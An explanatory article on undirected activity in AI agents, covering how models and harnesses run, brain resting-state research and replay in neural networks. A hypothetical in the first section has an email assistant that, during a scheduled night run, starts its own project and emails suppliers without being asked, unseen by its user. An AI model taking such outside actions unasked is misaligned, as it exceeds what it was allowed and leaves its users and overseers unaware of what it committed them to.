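# Undirected internal activity in AI systems and what it means for safety

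## What counts as undirected activity in an AI system?

Undirected activity in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is processing whose content no current task, question or instruction has specified. Interest in it comes largely from a comparison with the brain. The brain of a person resting in an armchair with no task is still "a maelstrom of ongoing electrical activity", in the words of *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a philosophical essay on language models. Some of this activity may help people plan and remember.

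A chatbot computes nothing when nobody is using it. But developers now also build software that runs a language model on a timer, or calls it again as soon as it has finished, and a model run this way can produce text that no user requested. Researchers don't know whether AI systems gain anything from such activity, as brains seem to. They also don't know how people should oversee it, since a common check on an AI system is to compare what it did with what somebody asked for. Both problems require some agreement on what counts as undirected activity, which depends on how these systems run.

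### How a language model runs

A language model is a program that continues text. At its core is a neural network, and the numbers that training has tuned inside that network are its *weights*. Text goes in and comes out as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, explain the cycle with the opening "Once upon a time". The network takes in those words and outputs a probability for every word that could follow. A sampling step picks one, most likely "there", and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The model makes one for each token it writes, so a 300-token reply takes 300 passes. Each pass computes

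P(next token | all tokens so far; weights)

and elapsed time appears nowhere in that expression. An operator could halt the model after any token, use the hardware for something else and resume much later. As *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* points out, the pause would have no effect on the output. Nobody can do this to a cook watching a pan or a child catching a ball.

The tokens so far have to fit into the *context window*, which OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request. Before they answer or act, many models write a *reasoning trace*, which is working text that the user may never see. Its tokens take up room in the same window.

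Shanahan and Singler note that after a reply the model is dormant until more text arrives, and that it is just as dormant in any gap between two tokens. If it writes "I often think about human history", the sentence cannot refer to thinking that went on while the user was away. They were describing commercial systems of early 2024 and said that these were not limits in principle, but the basic arrangement has lasted. OpenAI still describes each request as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for the company's Claude models, developers must send the whole conversation with every request. They can even insert replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them.

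Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the developer. In Anthropic's version, still in beta, a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Storage saves resending text, but the model does not process the stored transcript between requests. The model's weights also do not change during a conversation. Developers may add transcripts to later training data, but according to Shanahan and Singler, this takes weeks or months to have any effect.

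In a deployed language model, undirected activity can occur during a call that someone made for another purpose, as when a model doing a sum also processes something unnecessary for the sum. Otherwise, it has to come from software that calls the model when no one has asked for anything.

### What the surrounding software adds

That software is the *harness*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from context to output, and a harness as the execution system around it. The harness controls what text reaches the model, which tools the model can call, where the system keeps its records and when it stops. The model and harness together make an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory so it can act over many steps. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context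 for the next call. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential, because a system without one is a text generator that answers once and stops.

Most harnesses for long-running work include a *memory store*, a set of files or records that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. These stores are usually simple. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable notes and small databases. A memory store matters here because it lets past activity affect later sessions without any change to the weights. For example, a note the agent writes on Monday can enter its context window on Tuesday and change its answer to a question first asked that day.

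Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), which announces the institute's own harness, groups harnesses into three kinds by what triggers the next call.

A *reactive* harness starts when a message arrives, works until the job is done and then stops. Ordinary chatbots and most coding assistants work like this.

A *scheduled* harness adds a timer that wakes the agent at intervals, often to go through a checklist. *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that Anthropic had made scheduled runs publicly available for the agents it hosts. The marketing term "always-on" usually refers to something close to this. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) says that such an agent "spends most of its time asleep". When an event arrives, the agent works for a while, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep.

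In a *continuous* harness, such as Headlong, each output triggers the next call, so the agent never waits for input. "Continuous" describes only the schedule of calls. The model still runs as a series of separate forward passes, and all of the agent's activity stops if the loop stops.

Real products mix these designs. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, the agent may still wake for a single turn when a background command finishes, even if the user has switched off the recurring timer. The kind of harness also doesn't determine whether the activity is undirected. A timer that starts the same checklist every morning produces work without a new request, but someone specified all of that work beforehand. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unasked, makes the same point about reminders. A reminder "speaks first", but the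 user has already set when it will go off, so the system hasn't decided to take the initiative.

### Four conditions that people run together

People who write about idle or spontaneous AI may mean that the system had no outside input, that it had no task, that nobody asked for what it did, or that it wasn't pursuing a goal. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Psychologists who study mind-wandering have run into much the same confusion.

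An AI system's activity can be directed even when the system receives no outside input. Marcusson-Clavertz, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering*, sort the thoughts of a student in a lecture by whether they depend on what is going on in the room and whether they concern the lecture. A student distracted by someone's phone call is off the task but is responding to a stimulus. One who silently checks whether the last point made sense has turned away from the stimulus but is still on the task. Similarly, an agent that works on a proof for six hours without any new input is still directed, because the assignment governs what it does.

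It is hard to give an AI system no task at all, because a language model needs some text to continue and somebody has to write the opening. In the experiment behind *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the standing instructions told each agent that it had no external task and must choose for itself what to explore, which is still an instruction. The same difficulty arises in studies of people. Sheth, Doswell and colleagues (2026), in *Phenomenology of the stream of thought*, studied people at rest by sitting them in front of a blank screen and telling them to let their thoughts unfold naturally. Both instructions call for activity but leave its content open, and the definition of undirected activity depends on whether that content is specified.

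An agent may also have a task and do something nobody asked for alongside it. *Time, valence, and imagination* makes the same distinction for people, between thought that wanders despite a task and thought that wanders because there is none. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses "proactive" for behaviour that anticipates a user's needs without an explicit request. Tang and colleagues are stricter, and count an action as proactive only if the agent introduced something that the specification in force at the time did not entail, such as a new subgoal or a commitment to act in the outside world. Choosing the wording of a requested letter does not qualify. In their account, a specification may determine an action completely, state only a loose objective, or be empty, so undirectedness comes in degrees. Many of the interesting cases fall under loose objectives.

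Having *no goal* is another separate condition, and probably the rarest of these. *Why does the mind wander?* (Shepherd, 2019) reviews evidence that when people's minds drift unintentionally, their thoughts very often turn to other goals they hold. In one experiment it describes, researchers told participants that they would soon have to answer questions about the American states, then gave them a different task. About 70 percent of the participants' off-task thoughts were about US geography. Sheth and colleagues found that people sometimes experience a thought as both free and directed. They interrupted 708 participants more than 32,000 times in total. Participants rated their thoughts as freely moving about twice as often as deliberately directed, but gave high ratings for both on 12 percent of occasions. Similarly, a project that an agent starts on its own may be purposeful from the first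 step, but it still counts as undirected because nobody instructed the agent to pursue that purpose.

### Four questions for any case

Since the labels are unreliable, it is more useful to ask the same questions of each system.

*What starts the activity?* The answer may be a message, an outside event, a timer or the agent's own previous output.

A user, the developer who wrote the standing instructions, or the model can choose the activity's content. The model chooses it in the sense that its own earlier text determines what comes next.

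Undirected activity can differ in what it leaves behind. Text in a log has no further effect on the agent unless something feeds it back into a context window. An entry in a memory store can affect any later session that reads it. Changed weights affect every later use of that version of the model, and people can't read them the way they read notes.

A user's screen doesn't reliably show whether a model has been active. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes agent software in which a scheduled turn may end with a marker that means there is nothing to report. The user then receives no message, even though the model has run, perhaps at some length.

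Suppose a small company gives an employee an email assistant, a language model in a harness with access to a mailbox and a folder of notes. One afternoon the employee asks it to find a supplier's latest quote and draft a reply. At two the next morning, a timer activates it with a standing instruction to tidy its notes. This is a simple form of what researchers call sleep-time compute, the processing of known material before a question about it arrives. A week later, during another night run, the assistant finds several complaints about late deliveries. It starts a spreadsheet comparing suppliers and asks two of them for price lists.

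| | Answering the request | Tidying the notes | Starting a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | The employee's message | A timer | The same timer, then the agent's own output |
| Who chooses the content? | The employee | The developer names the job; the model selects what to keep | The model |
| What does it leave behind? | A draft and a log entry | A rewritten memory store | A spreadsheet, new notes and two sent emails |
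| Who can see it? | The employee sees the draft | Anyone who opens the notes | The suppliers, and anyone who checks the sent mail |

The draft reply is directed activity, even though the employee did not dictate its wording or the order of the search.

The note-tidying falls in between. The instruction specifies the material and the kind of work, but leaves the assistant to decide which notes to keep and how to condense them. If the assistant reduces two late emails to "this supplier is unreliable", that judgement may be in its context the next time the employee asks about the supplier. The employee never requested the judgement and may not know it exists.

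The supplier project is undirected by any reasonable reading, although it began with the same timer as the tidying, and someone who looked only at the schedule would group the two together. The project's steps also differ considerably in how much they matter. Oh and colleagues distinguish preparing material, suggesting it for review and executing without further confirmation. The spreadsheet is preparation as long as it stays in the folder. A message offering it to the employee would be a suggestion. The emails to the suppliers are execution, and the suppliers may well read them before anyone at the company knows the project exists.

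None of this changes the model's weights. The developer would have to decide to do that separately, for instance by training a later model on the assistant's transcripts, and the effects could then reach people who had never used this mailbox.

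## What does a resting brain do, and do AI models have a counterpart?

Brain-imaging researchers discovered the best-known form of resting activity by accident. To find out which parts of the brain handle a task, they scanned volunteers during the task and during an easier control condition, then subtracted one image from the other. They expected activity to rise during the task, but in some regions it fell.

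In *Common Blood Flow Changes across Visual Tasks*, Shulman, Fiez and colleagues (1997) checked whether these falls had a pattern by reanalysing nine positron emission tomography (PET) experiments with 132 volunteers in all. PET follows a radioactive tracer and can measure blood flow in the brain. Volunteers either did something with the images on a screen or just looked at them. The different active tasks lowered blood flow in much the same places, including the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus (on the midline towards the back), and parts of the parietal lobes on either side.

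Shulman and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Tasks in general might suppress these regions. Or people who are just looking at a screen might be doing something that a task interrupts, such as talking silently to themselves or keeping track of their surroundings, bodies and moods.

Subtracting images cannot settle this. If a volunteer daydreams in the control condition, the regions that support daydreaming become active there, and any task that ends the daydream will appear to switch them off. Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, therefore looked for a measure of activity that did not depend on a second condition. They chose the oxygen extraction fraction:

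oxygen extraction fraction = oxygen the tissue uses ÷ oxygen the blood delivers

When a region briefly becomes more active, its blood supply rises by more than its oxygen use, so it uses a smaller fraction of the oxygen delivered. Suppose the blood delivers 100 units of oxygen and the tissue uses 40. If delivery rises to 130 and use only to 42, the fraction drops from 40 to 32 percent. If resting activates a region, that region should therefore have a lower fraction than the rest of the brain.

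None of these regions did in either of two groups of 19 adults who lay awake with their eyes closed. In a third group of 11, blood flow in these regions did not change significantly when people opened their eyes and looked at a cross. Yet the posterior cingulate and precuneus used 35 to 40 percent more oxygen than the average across the brain's hemispheres, and their blood flow was proportionally higher. Raichle and colleagues concluded that such regions are steadily active in a resting person and become less active when a task demands attention. They called this a default mode, and the regions became known as the *default mode network*.

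They treat the brain's average extraction fraction as the zero point. By this measure, a region counts as active only if its activity has risen above its usual level. The method doesn't show what the steady activity is for or what the volunteers were thinking.

The default mode network may not always become less active during tasks. *Task-evoked deactivations* (Blazey, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which Raichle co-authored, simultaneously measured two signals in 22 adults aged 65 to 78. These were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, and glucose use, which should fall if neurons are doing less. The volunteers rested, pressed a button whenever they saw a checkerboard, or thought of words to complete stems such as "HOU". During the tasks, the network's fMRI signal fell, as usual, but its glucose use did not fall and typically rose. Some of the decrease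 reappeared when the researchers measured each region relative to the whole brain. In these volunteers, then, the network seems to have become less active only in comparison with other regions. The sample was small and limited to older adults, and earlier studies found that glucose use in the posterior cingulate can rise or fall depending on the task.

### What the energy figures show

The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and estimated that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's energy use by only 5 percent. At that rate, 20 days of constant concentration would use about one extra day's worth of the brain's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025).

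Much of the energy a resting brain uses has nothing to do with thought, so its energy use doesn't show that it is thinking almost as hard as a busy one. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling between neurons takes about 70 percent of the energy used in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, and 18 percent in white matter, the long-distance wiring. The rest keeps cells electrically charged and in good repair.

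Not all of the signalling is thought either, because the brain also has to regulate heart rate, breathing, temperature and blood sugar. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, suspects that most of the baseline energy is used to predict what the body will need next. A language model has no body to regulate, so the 5 percent figure gives little reason to expect that it would benefit from running while idle. A better reason would have to come from what the resting activity achieves.

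### What the default mode network may do

The network tends to be active when people remember events from their own lives, imagine future ones, think about themselves, or work out what someone else believes. Each of these requires them to mentally construct a situation that is not in front of them.

The default mode network also responds to stories. When several people listen to the same story, activity in their networks rises and falls together. The match disappears if researchers scramble the story or play it in a language the listeners don't know. This suggests that the network helps link ideas over time into a single account, even while the listener is paying attention to the outside world.

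There are other proposals for what resting activity does. Raichle and colleagues first suggested that the regions at the back generally monitor the surroundings, for instance for predators, while those at the front assess what matters. *Unrest at rest* (2007) proposes that activity at rest may help to consolidate past experience, an idea close to research on replay in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. These proposals are compatible, but an engineer would build quite different systems depending on which one they followed.

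### Is rest just another task?

A volunteer who lies in a scanner with no instructions may plan dinner, worry about the noise or count the minutes. In *Does the brain have a baseline?* (2007), Morcom and Fletcher argued on similar grounds that rest has no special status and is just another condition, one the experimenter cannot control. A later review, *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?*, reports that they also saw no evidence that how much energy the brain uses at rest matters for the study of cognition.

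Their case is stronger because the default mode network becomes more active during some tasks, such as when an experimenter asks someone to recall a childhood holiday. Researchers once called it the "task-negative" network, but many now consider the name misleading.

Raichle and Snyder (2007) opened their reply with a quotation from the neurologist Lord Brain: "Confusion springs from a failure to distinguish between psychological, physiological and anatomical accounts." The baseline in the 2001 paper was physiological. It concerned blood and oxygen, so it could hold even if every volunteer was daydreaming.

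A stronger reply is that people under anaesthesia cannot be daydreaming, yet regions in the same network still become more and less active together, as *Unrest at rest* points out. Some of the brain's organised activity therefore needs neither a task nor conscious thought. Morcom and Fletcher are still right that a scan of an awake person at rest mixes this activity with whatever was on the person's mind, and the scan alone cannot separate the two.

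### What people gain and lose when their minds wander

To learn what people are thinking at rest, researchers have to ask them. Christoff, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Experience sampling during fMRI*, interrupted volunteers doing a dull task in a scanner and asked whether their minds had been on the task. The default mode network was more active just before volunteers reported that their minds had wandered, but so were regions that people use for deliberate control. Wandering thought can apparently involve some of the same brain systems as planned thought.

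In the best-known study of mind wandering, *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) contacted 2,250 adults through a phone app at random moments of the day. Each time, people rated their happiness and reported what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. Their minds were wandering in 46.9 percent of the reports. People were less happy when their minds wandered than when they focused on what they were doing, except when they were thinking about something pleasant, when they were about equally happy. Mind wandering explained 10.8 percent of the variation in a person's happiness from moment to moment, while the activity explained 4.6 percent.

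Killingsworth and Gilbert thought that mind-wandering generally caused the unhappiness, since it tended to come first. Poerio, Totterdell and Miles (2013), in *Mind-wandering and negative mood*, also sampled people through the day, but found that sadness tended to come before wandering, and that people felt worse afterwards only if their thoughts had been negative. The content of the thoughts may therefore affect mood more than the wandering itself.

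There is firmer evidence that mind-wandering interferes with the task at hand. *Mind-Wandering, Cognition, and Performance* (Randall, Oswald and Beier, 2014) combined results from 88 samples of adults. People whose minds wandered more generally performed worse, and the link was stronger for complex tasks.

The main counterclaim is that wandering helps creative *incubation*, the improvement that sometimes follows when a person puts a problem aside. In *Inspired by Distraction*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) asked 145 volunteers to list unusual uses for everyday objects. One group then spent 12 minutes on a demanding memory task, another on an easy task and a third resting, while a fourth had no break. When the volunteers returned to the same objects, the easy-task group improved by about 40 percent, while the other groups, including the one that had rested, hardly improved. The easy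 task had also allowed more wandering than the demanding one, so Baird and colleagues attributed the improvement to wandering. On objects they had not seen before, the easy-task group did no better than the others.

That explanation has not held up well. Murray, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?*, tested it again and found no evidence that mind wandering during a break made people more creative. Incubation has better support. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found a modest overall benefit. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. For some word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest.

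A break can help with a problem someone has already worked on, but it isn't clear that wandering thoughts are the reason. Shepherd's review found that these thoughts are often about people's other goals, which could be useful in ways that a test with bricks and paper clips wouldn't measure.

### Looking for the network in a language model

Several research groups have compared the internal activity of language models with brain networks, including this one. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, used fMRI recordings of 59 people listening to a story. They ran the same story through four models, BERT and three generations of Llama, and recorded how each artificial neuron's activity changed during the story. They counted 131,072 such neurons in a Llama model, so they condensed the neurons' activity into 64 typical patterns and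 used these to predict the activity of each part of the listeners' brains.

In all four models, the default mode network was among the brain networks that these patterns matched most often. But a single pattern usually matched several networks, and in some matches brain activity fell as the pattern rose. The study also gave people and models the same story. Activity in the default mode network changes with the plot, so anything else that changes with the plot will tend to correlate with it. A change of scene, for example, may alter activity in both the listener and the model, regardless of what either does after the story ends.

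*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used a more active task. Its brain data came from 170 people who had to think of an original use for an object or, as a control, name one of its typical properties. For a kite, one person answered "a paper to write on" in the first task and "rectangular" in the second. The researchers gave the same instructions to about 20 models. For each pair of objects, they measured how much a person's brain responses differed and how much a model's internal activity differed, then checked whether the two sets of differences ranked the pairs in a similar order.

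Larger models resembled the default mode network more closely (r = 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and so did models that gave more original answers (r = 0.52). Both correlations were measured after a model had read the instructions but before it began to answer, and across the whole set of models they weakened once answering began. Each correlation came from a different method of condensing a model's activity and was weaker under the other method. The correlations were absent in the control task and in a brain network that deals with movement. But in most configurations, the overall similarity between the models and the default mode network was about as high in the control task as in the creative one.

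Ismayilzada and colleagues also replaced the instructions with an empty prompt or a row of # signs. Neither size nor originality then correlated significantly with similarity to the brain, so the relationship depended on the task being there. Of these studies, this one came closest to examining a model with nothing to do, but it didn't test for a resting state, because the people in the comparison were all doing a task.

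In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used brain-mapping methods but no brain data. They studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each pair of heads, they calculated from the weights how strongly one could influence the other, and measured how closely their activity rose and fell together as the model ran. They then grouped the heads by shared activity.

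Previous work on GPT-2 Small, an early model with 144 heads, had identified 26 heads that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and sorted them into seven roles. The new groups partly matched these roles, scoring about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a copy of the network with random weights, the score was 0.05. Training had therefore organised the heads in a way that shows up without any particular task.

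Li and colleagues call this activity "resting-state", by analogy with a scan of a person at rest. To record it, they ran the model on 100,000 tokens of miscellaneous text. For a person, this would be like reading many unrelated pages with no questions to answer, but with every word still supplied from outside. They call the comparison "purely methodological" and do not claim that the models work as brains do.

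The default mode network may not be the right part of the brain to compare with a language model. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that the brain's core language system builds only a shallow representation of what a sentence means. This system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence that makes sense. The paper proposes that, for deeper understanding, the brain passes information on to regions that model minds, objects and places. It likens early language models such as GPT-2 to the language system alone. But it leaves open how much can be learned from text, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-2, so the paper gives reason to doubt the comparison with the default mode network but doesn't refute it.

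### What would count as a resting state?

Some of the evidence for a resting state in the brain has no counterpart in the model studies. Brain activity continues when the experimenter supplies no task and no new stimulus, and it is organised even under anaesthesia. Activity also changes in the same regions at the start of many different tasks.

A language model does not meet the first of these conditions, because it is inactive between forward passes, even if its activity while reading closely resembles a brain scan.

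Researchers could still test a looser version of the idea by repeating Shulman and colleagues' comparison in a model. They could run the model on undemanding text and on many kinds of difficult problem, then check whether the same components are less active on every kind of problem. A positive result would reveal something about how models divide up their work, although the model would be processing input in both conditions.

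The analogy is more useful as a source of hypotheses about function. When nothing demands their attention, people go over the past, prepare for the future and think about what others want. An agent that has to act later on what it knows now might benefit from doing the same, even if nothing inside it resembles a default mode network. To test this, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same experience and the same total amount of computing. One copy would use part of its computing before the next task arrives, and the other would save all of it for the task. If the first copy did better, the idle work would have been useful.

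## Does offline replay help artificial networks learn?

*Replay* is the reactivation or reuse of past experience after it has ended, usually to learn from it. It is one of the main proposed benefits of the brain's activity at rest. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* explains that many neurons in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places. Recordings from them can therefore show what resting activity represents more clearly than a scan of a resting person can.

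### Replay in sleeping rats

These neurons are called *place cells*, and each fires mostly when the animal is in one spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once in each of three rats. Two of the rats searched a box for scattered food, and the third ran on a track with four arms. The researchers also recorded about 20 minutes of sleep both before and after each session.

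If two place cells prefer nearby spots, they fire together when the rat runs past. These pairs also fired together more in the sleep after the session than in the sleep before it. Pairs that preferred separate spots showed no such increase, so the change depended on where the rat had just been. The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, so just over a third of it was left by then. This figure is rough because Wilson and McNaughton fitted their decay curves to only three points.

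Earlier studies compared pairs of cells, so they could not show whether the brain was repeating a whole route in order. Later recordings showed that it does. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviews evidence that place cells replay past routes both during rest and in the middle of a task.

The cells fired together most during *ripples*, short bursts of synchronised activity. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that if the hippocampus stores a pattern by strengthening the links between the cells involved, activity in a few of them can reactivate the rest. Random background noise would occasionally be enough to start this. They proposed that the hippocampus plays these patterns back to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which gradually takes over the memory.

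A year later, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly offered a reason for having two memory systems. In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), they argued that the hippocampus records single events quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns what many events have in common. Fast learning in the neocortex could damage existing memories, because the same connections store many of them. Suppose a neural network has learned that birds fly, and then trains only on penguins. Training will change connections that the network also uses for robins and sparrows, so the network may end up classing every bird as flightless.

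Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A network can avoid it by training on penguins and other birds mixed together. Replay could provide this mixture by alternating between recent and older memories. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers originally saw mixed training as an approximation of what the brain may do during sleep.

### How replay speeds up learning from rewards

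Replay is also useful in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Many such programs keep a value for each state they can be in, which estimates the reward still to come. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the program updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With a learning rate of 1, the update simplifies to V(s) ← r + γV(s′).

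A simple example is a corridor of five states, A to E, with a reward of 1 for leaving E and a discount of 0.9. All values start at zero. On the first run, only E's value changes, because the program gets no reward until it leaves E. On the second run, D's value rises to 0.9 because D leads to E. Each run extends the effect of the reward back by one state, so A's value doesn't change until the fifth run.

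| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 1 and one backward replay | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A program that remembers its first run can get the same values without moving again. It applies the update to the five remembered steps from last to first, so each update uses a value that has just been corrected.

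The order makes a large difference. If the program replayed the steps from first to last, only D would improve. If it picked steps at random, it would have to draw D, C, B and A in that order, with other draws allowed in between. Each draw has a one in five chance of being the next step needed, so this would take 20 draws on average.

The usual version in machine learning is *experience replay*, which Long-Ji Lin described in 1992. The program stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. As it learns, it repeatedly draws old records and updates its estimates from them as well as from new experience. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games drew its records at random, which let it use each record many times and kept runs of nearly identical frames from dominating the training.

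*Dyna*, which Richard Sutton developed in the early 1990s, adds a learned model of the environment:

1. The program takes a real step and updates its estimate of how good that action was.
2. It also updates its model, which predicts the reward and next state for each action.
3. It picks a state and action it has tried before, and gets the model's prediction of what would follow.
4. It updates its estimate as if that step had really happened.
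5. It repeats this imagined learning a set number of times before taking another real step.

If Dyna's model only stores what happened last time, Dyna is almost the same as experience replay. A model that generalises can also predict steps the program has never taken, but any mistakes it makes get into the value estimates.

People may do something similar while resting. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, volunteers learned where a first choice led, and later learned that the rewards there had changed. To revise the first choice, they had to combine two things they had learned separately. Those whose brain scans showed more signs of reactivating the first stage during rest planned better afterwards. This result is a correlation, and the scans were too slow to show whether the brain had replayed the steps in order.

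### Which memories are worth replaying?

An animal has far more memories than it has time to replay. In 2018, Mattar and Daw proposed a rule for choosing among them, which *Exploring replay* restates and extends:

value of replaying a memory = gain × need

*Gain* is the extra reward the animal can expect each time it visits a state, because the replay has changed what it does there. In symbols:

gain = Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] × Q_new(a)

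The sum runs over the actions available in that state. π is the probability of choosing an action, before or after the update, and Q_new is the action's updated value.

*Need* is the number of times the animal expects to visit the state, with later visits discounted:

need = Σ γⁱ × P(the animal is in that state i steps from now)

Suppose a rat always turns left at a junction. Turning left is worth 0.5, but replaying a memory would show that turning right is worth 0.8. The rat would then turn right, so the gain is 0.3. If the rat will reach the junction once, in two steps, the need is 0.9² = 0.81 and the replay is worth about 0.24. If the junction is 20 steps away, the need falls to 0.12 and the replay is worth about 0.04.

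This rule can explain the direction of replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the places just behind the animal, which favours backward replay like the sweep in the corridor. Before a run, need is highest for the places ahead, which favours forward replay. Rats on a straight track tend to show the same pattern.

By this rule, replay in the corridor would be worthless if the program could only move forward, because its estimates would improve without changing what it did. The rule also requires knowing what an update would change before deciding whether to make it. Mattar and Daw therefore presented it as a standard for which memories are best to replay, and left open how a brain might find them.

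### Can replay arise without being programmed?

In experience replay and Dyna, a programmer writes the instruction to replay. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that noise could set off stored patterns, which implies that a network might also replay without being instructed to. In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) worked out when this should happen and tested the prediction.

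A *recurrent network* feeds its activity at one moment into its activity at the next, so it can stay active without input. Krishna and colleagues trained such networks to track a simulated animal's position. The networks received only the animal's movements, like someone counting steps and turns in the dark. Their output had to match the activity of simulated place cells at the animal's true position. The researchers added random noise to the networks' internal activity at every moment, which would gradually make the position estimate less accurate unless the network corrected for it.

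They showed mathematically that a network doing this task nearly as well as possible should update its activity, r, in roughly this way:

change in r = [σ² ∇log p(r) + effect of movement] × Δt + σ × noise

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Δt is a short time step and p(r) is how often the network is in state r during the task. The term with p(r) pulls the activity towards states that are common during the task. This corrects for the noise, which tends to push the network into states that do not correspond to any likely position.

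When the simulated animal stops, the movement term drops to zero, but the noise still perturbs the activity and the correction still pulls it back towards familiar states. If the variance of the noise also doubles, the equation becomes *Langevin sampling*, a standard method for drawing random samples from p(r). The resting network should then visit each state about as often as it did during the task.

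The trained networks behaved much as predicted. With no movement input, their activity traced smooth paths through the simulated space, although it covered the space less evenly than during the task. In networks trained on an animal that kept to a ring in the middle of the space, the resting activity also formed a ring, with or without the extra noise. Networks trained to track which way an animal's head was pointing also revisited familiar states at rest.

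Reactivation did not require noise. Networks that had never had any noise still returned to familiar states when their input stopped, but each path covered less of the space. Adding noise only at rest made the paths erratic, with jumps from place to place. Noise produced wide but orderly exploration only in networks that had trained with it.

The theory predicts which states a resting network will visit, but not in what order. In one test with mostly anticlockwise head movements, the resting activity partly followed the same direction but sometimes reversed. The theory is also limited to a narrow class of tasks, in which a network tracks a quantity using only information about how that quantity changes.

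Krishna and colleagues did not test whether reactivation improved the networks. They suggest it may be a side effect of learning to cope with noise, although a brain could still make use of it. If so, finding replay in a brain region is not enough to show that the region evolved to replay memories. An ordinary language model cannot have this kind of undirected activity because it is inactive between forward passes.

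Training can also determine when replay happens. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* describes a network that learned when to pause and simulate possible routes through a maze. Its simulations resembled replay recorded in rats on a similar task. This replay helped the network make an immediate decision without changing its weights.

### Early sleep phases for neural networks

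Other researchers have built replay into networks to prevent catastrophic forgetting. The simplest method is to keep all the old training data and mix it with the new, but this takes more storage with every task. Alternatively, a network can generate its own imitations of old examples. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, reported that this had worked surprisingly well on toy problems but was hard to scale up.

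In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried a method closer to spontaneous replay. After a network had trained on a new task, they switched its neurons to an on-or-off mode and gave it noisy images. Each pixel came on at random, more often if it had been bright on average in past training images. They gave the network no actual old images during this phase.

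A simple rule changed the weights. If one neuron fired and then the next neuron fired, the connection between them strengthened. If the later neuron fired while the earlier one was silent, the connection weakened. The rule used no correct answers or measure of error.

In the main tests, networks learned ten kinds of image two at a time, with a sleep phase after each pair. On handwritten digits, average accuracy across all ten was 19 percent without sleep and 48 percent with it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, sleep raised it from 19 to 44 percent. Networks that trained on all ten kinds at once reached 98 percent on the digits and 72 percent on CIFAR-10. The sleep phase recovered a good deal of what the networks seemed to have lost, which means some information about the old tasks had survived in the weights.

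Sleep could also make a network worse at what it had just learned. In a test with photographs of birds, sleep raised accuracy on the half of the species learned first from 5 to 63 percent, but lowered accuracy on the half learned second from 95 to 45 percent.

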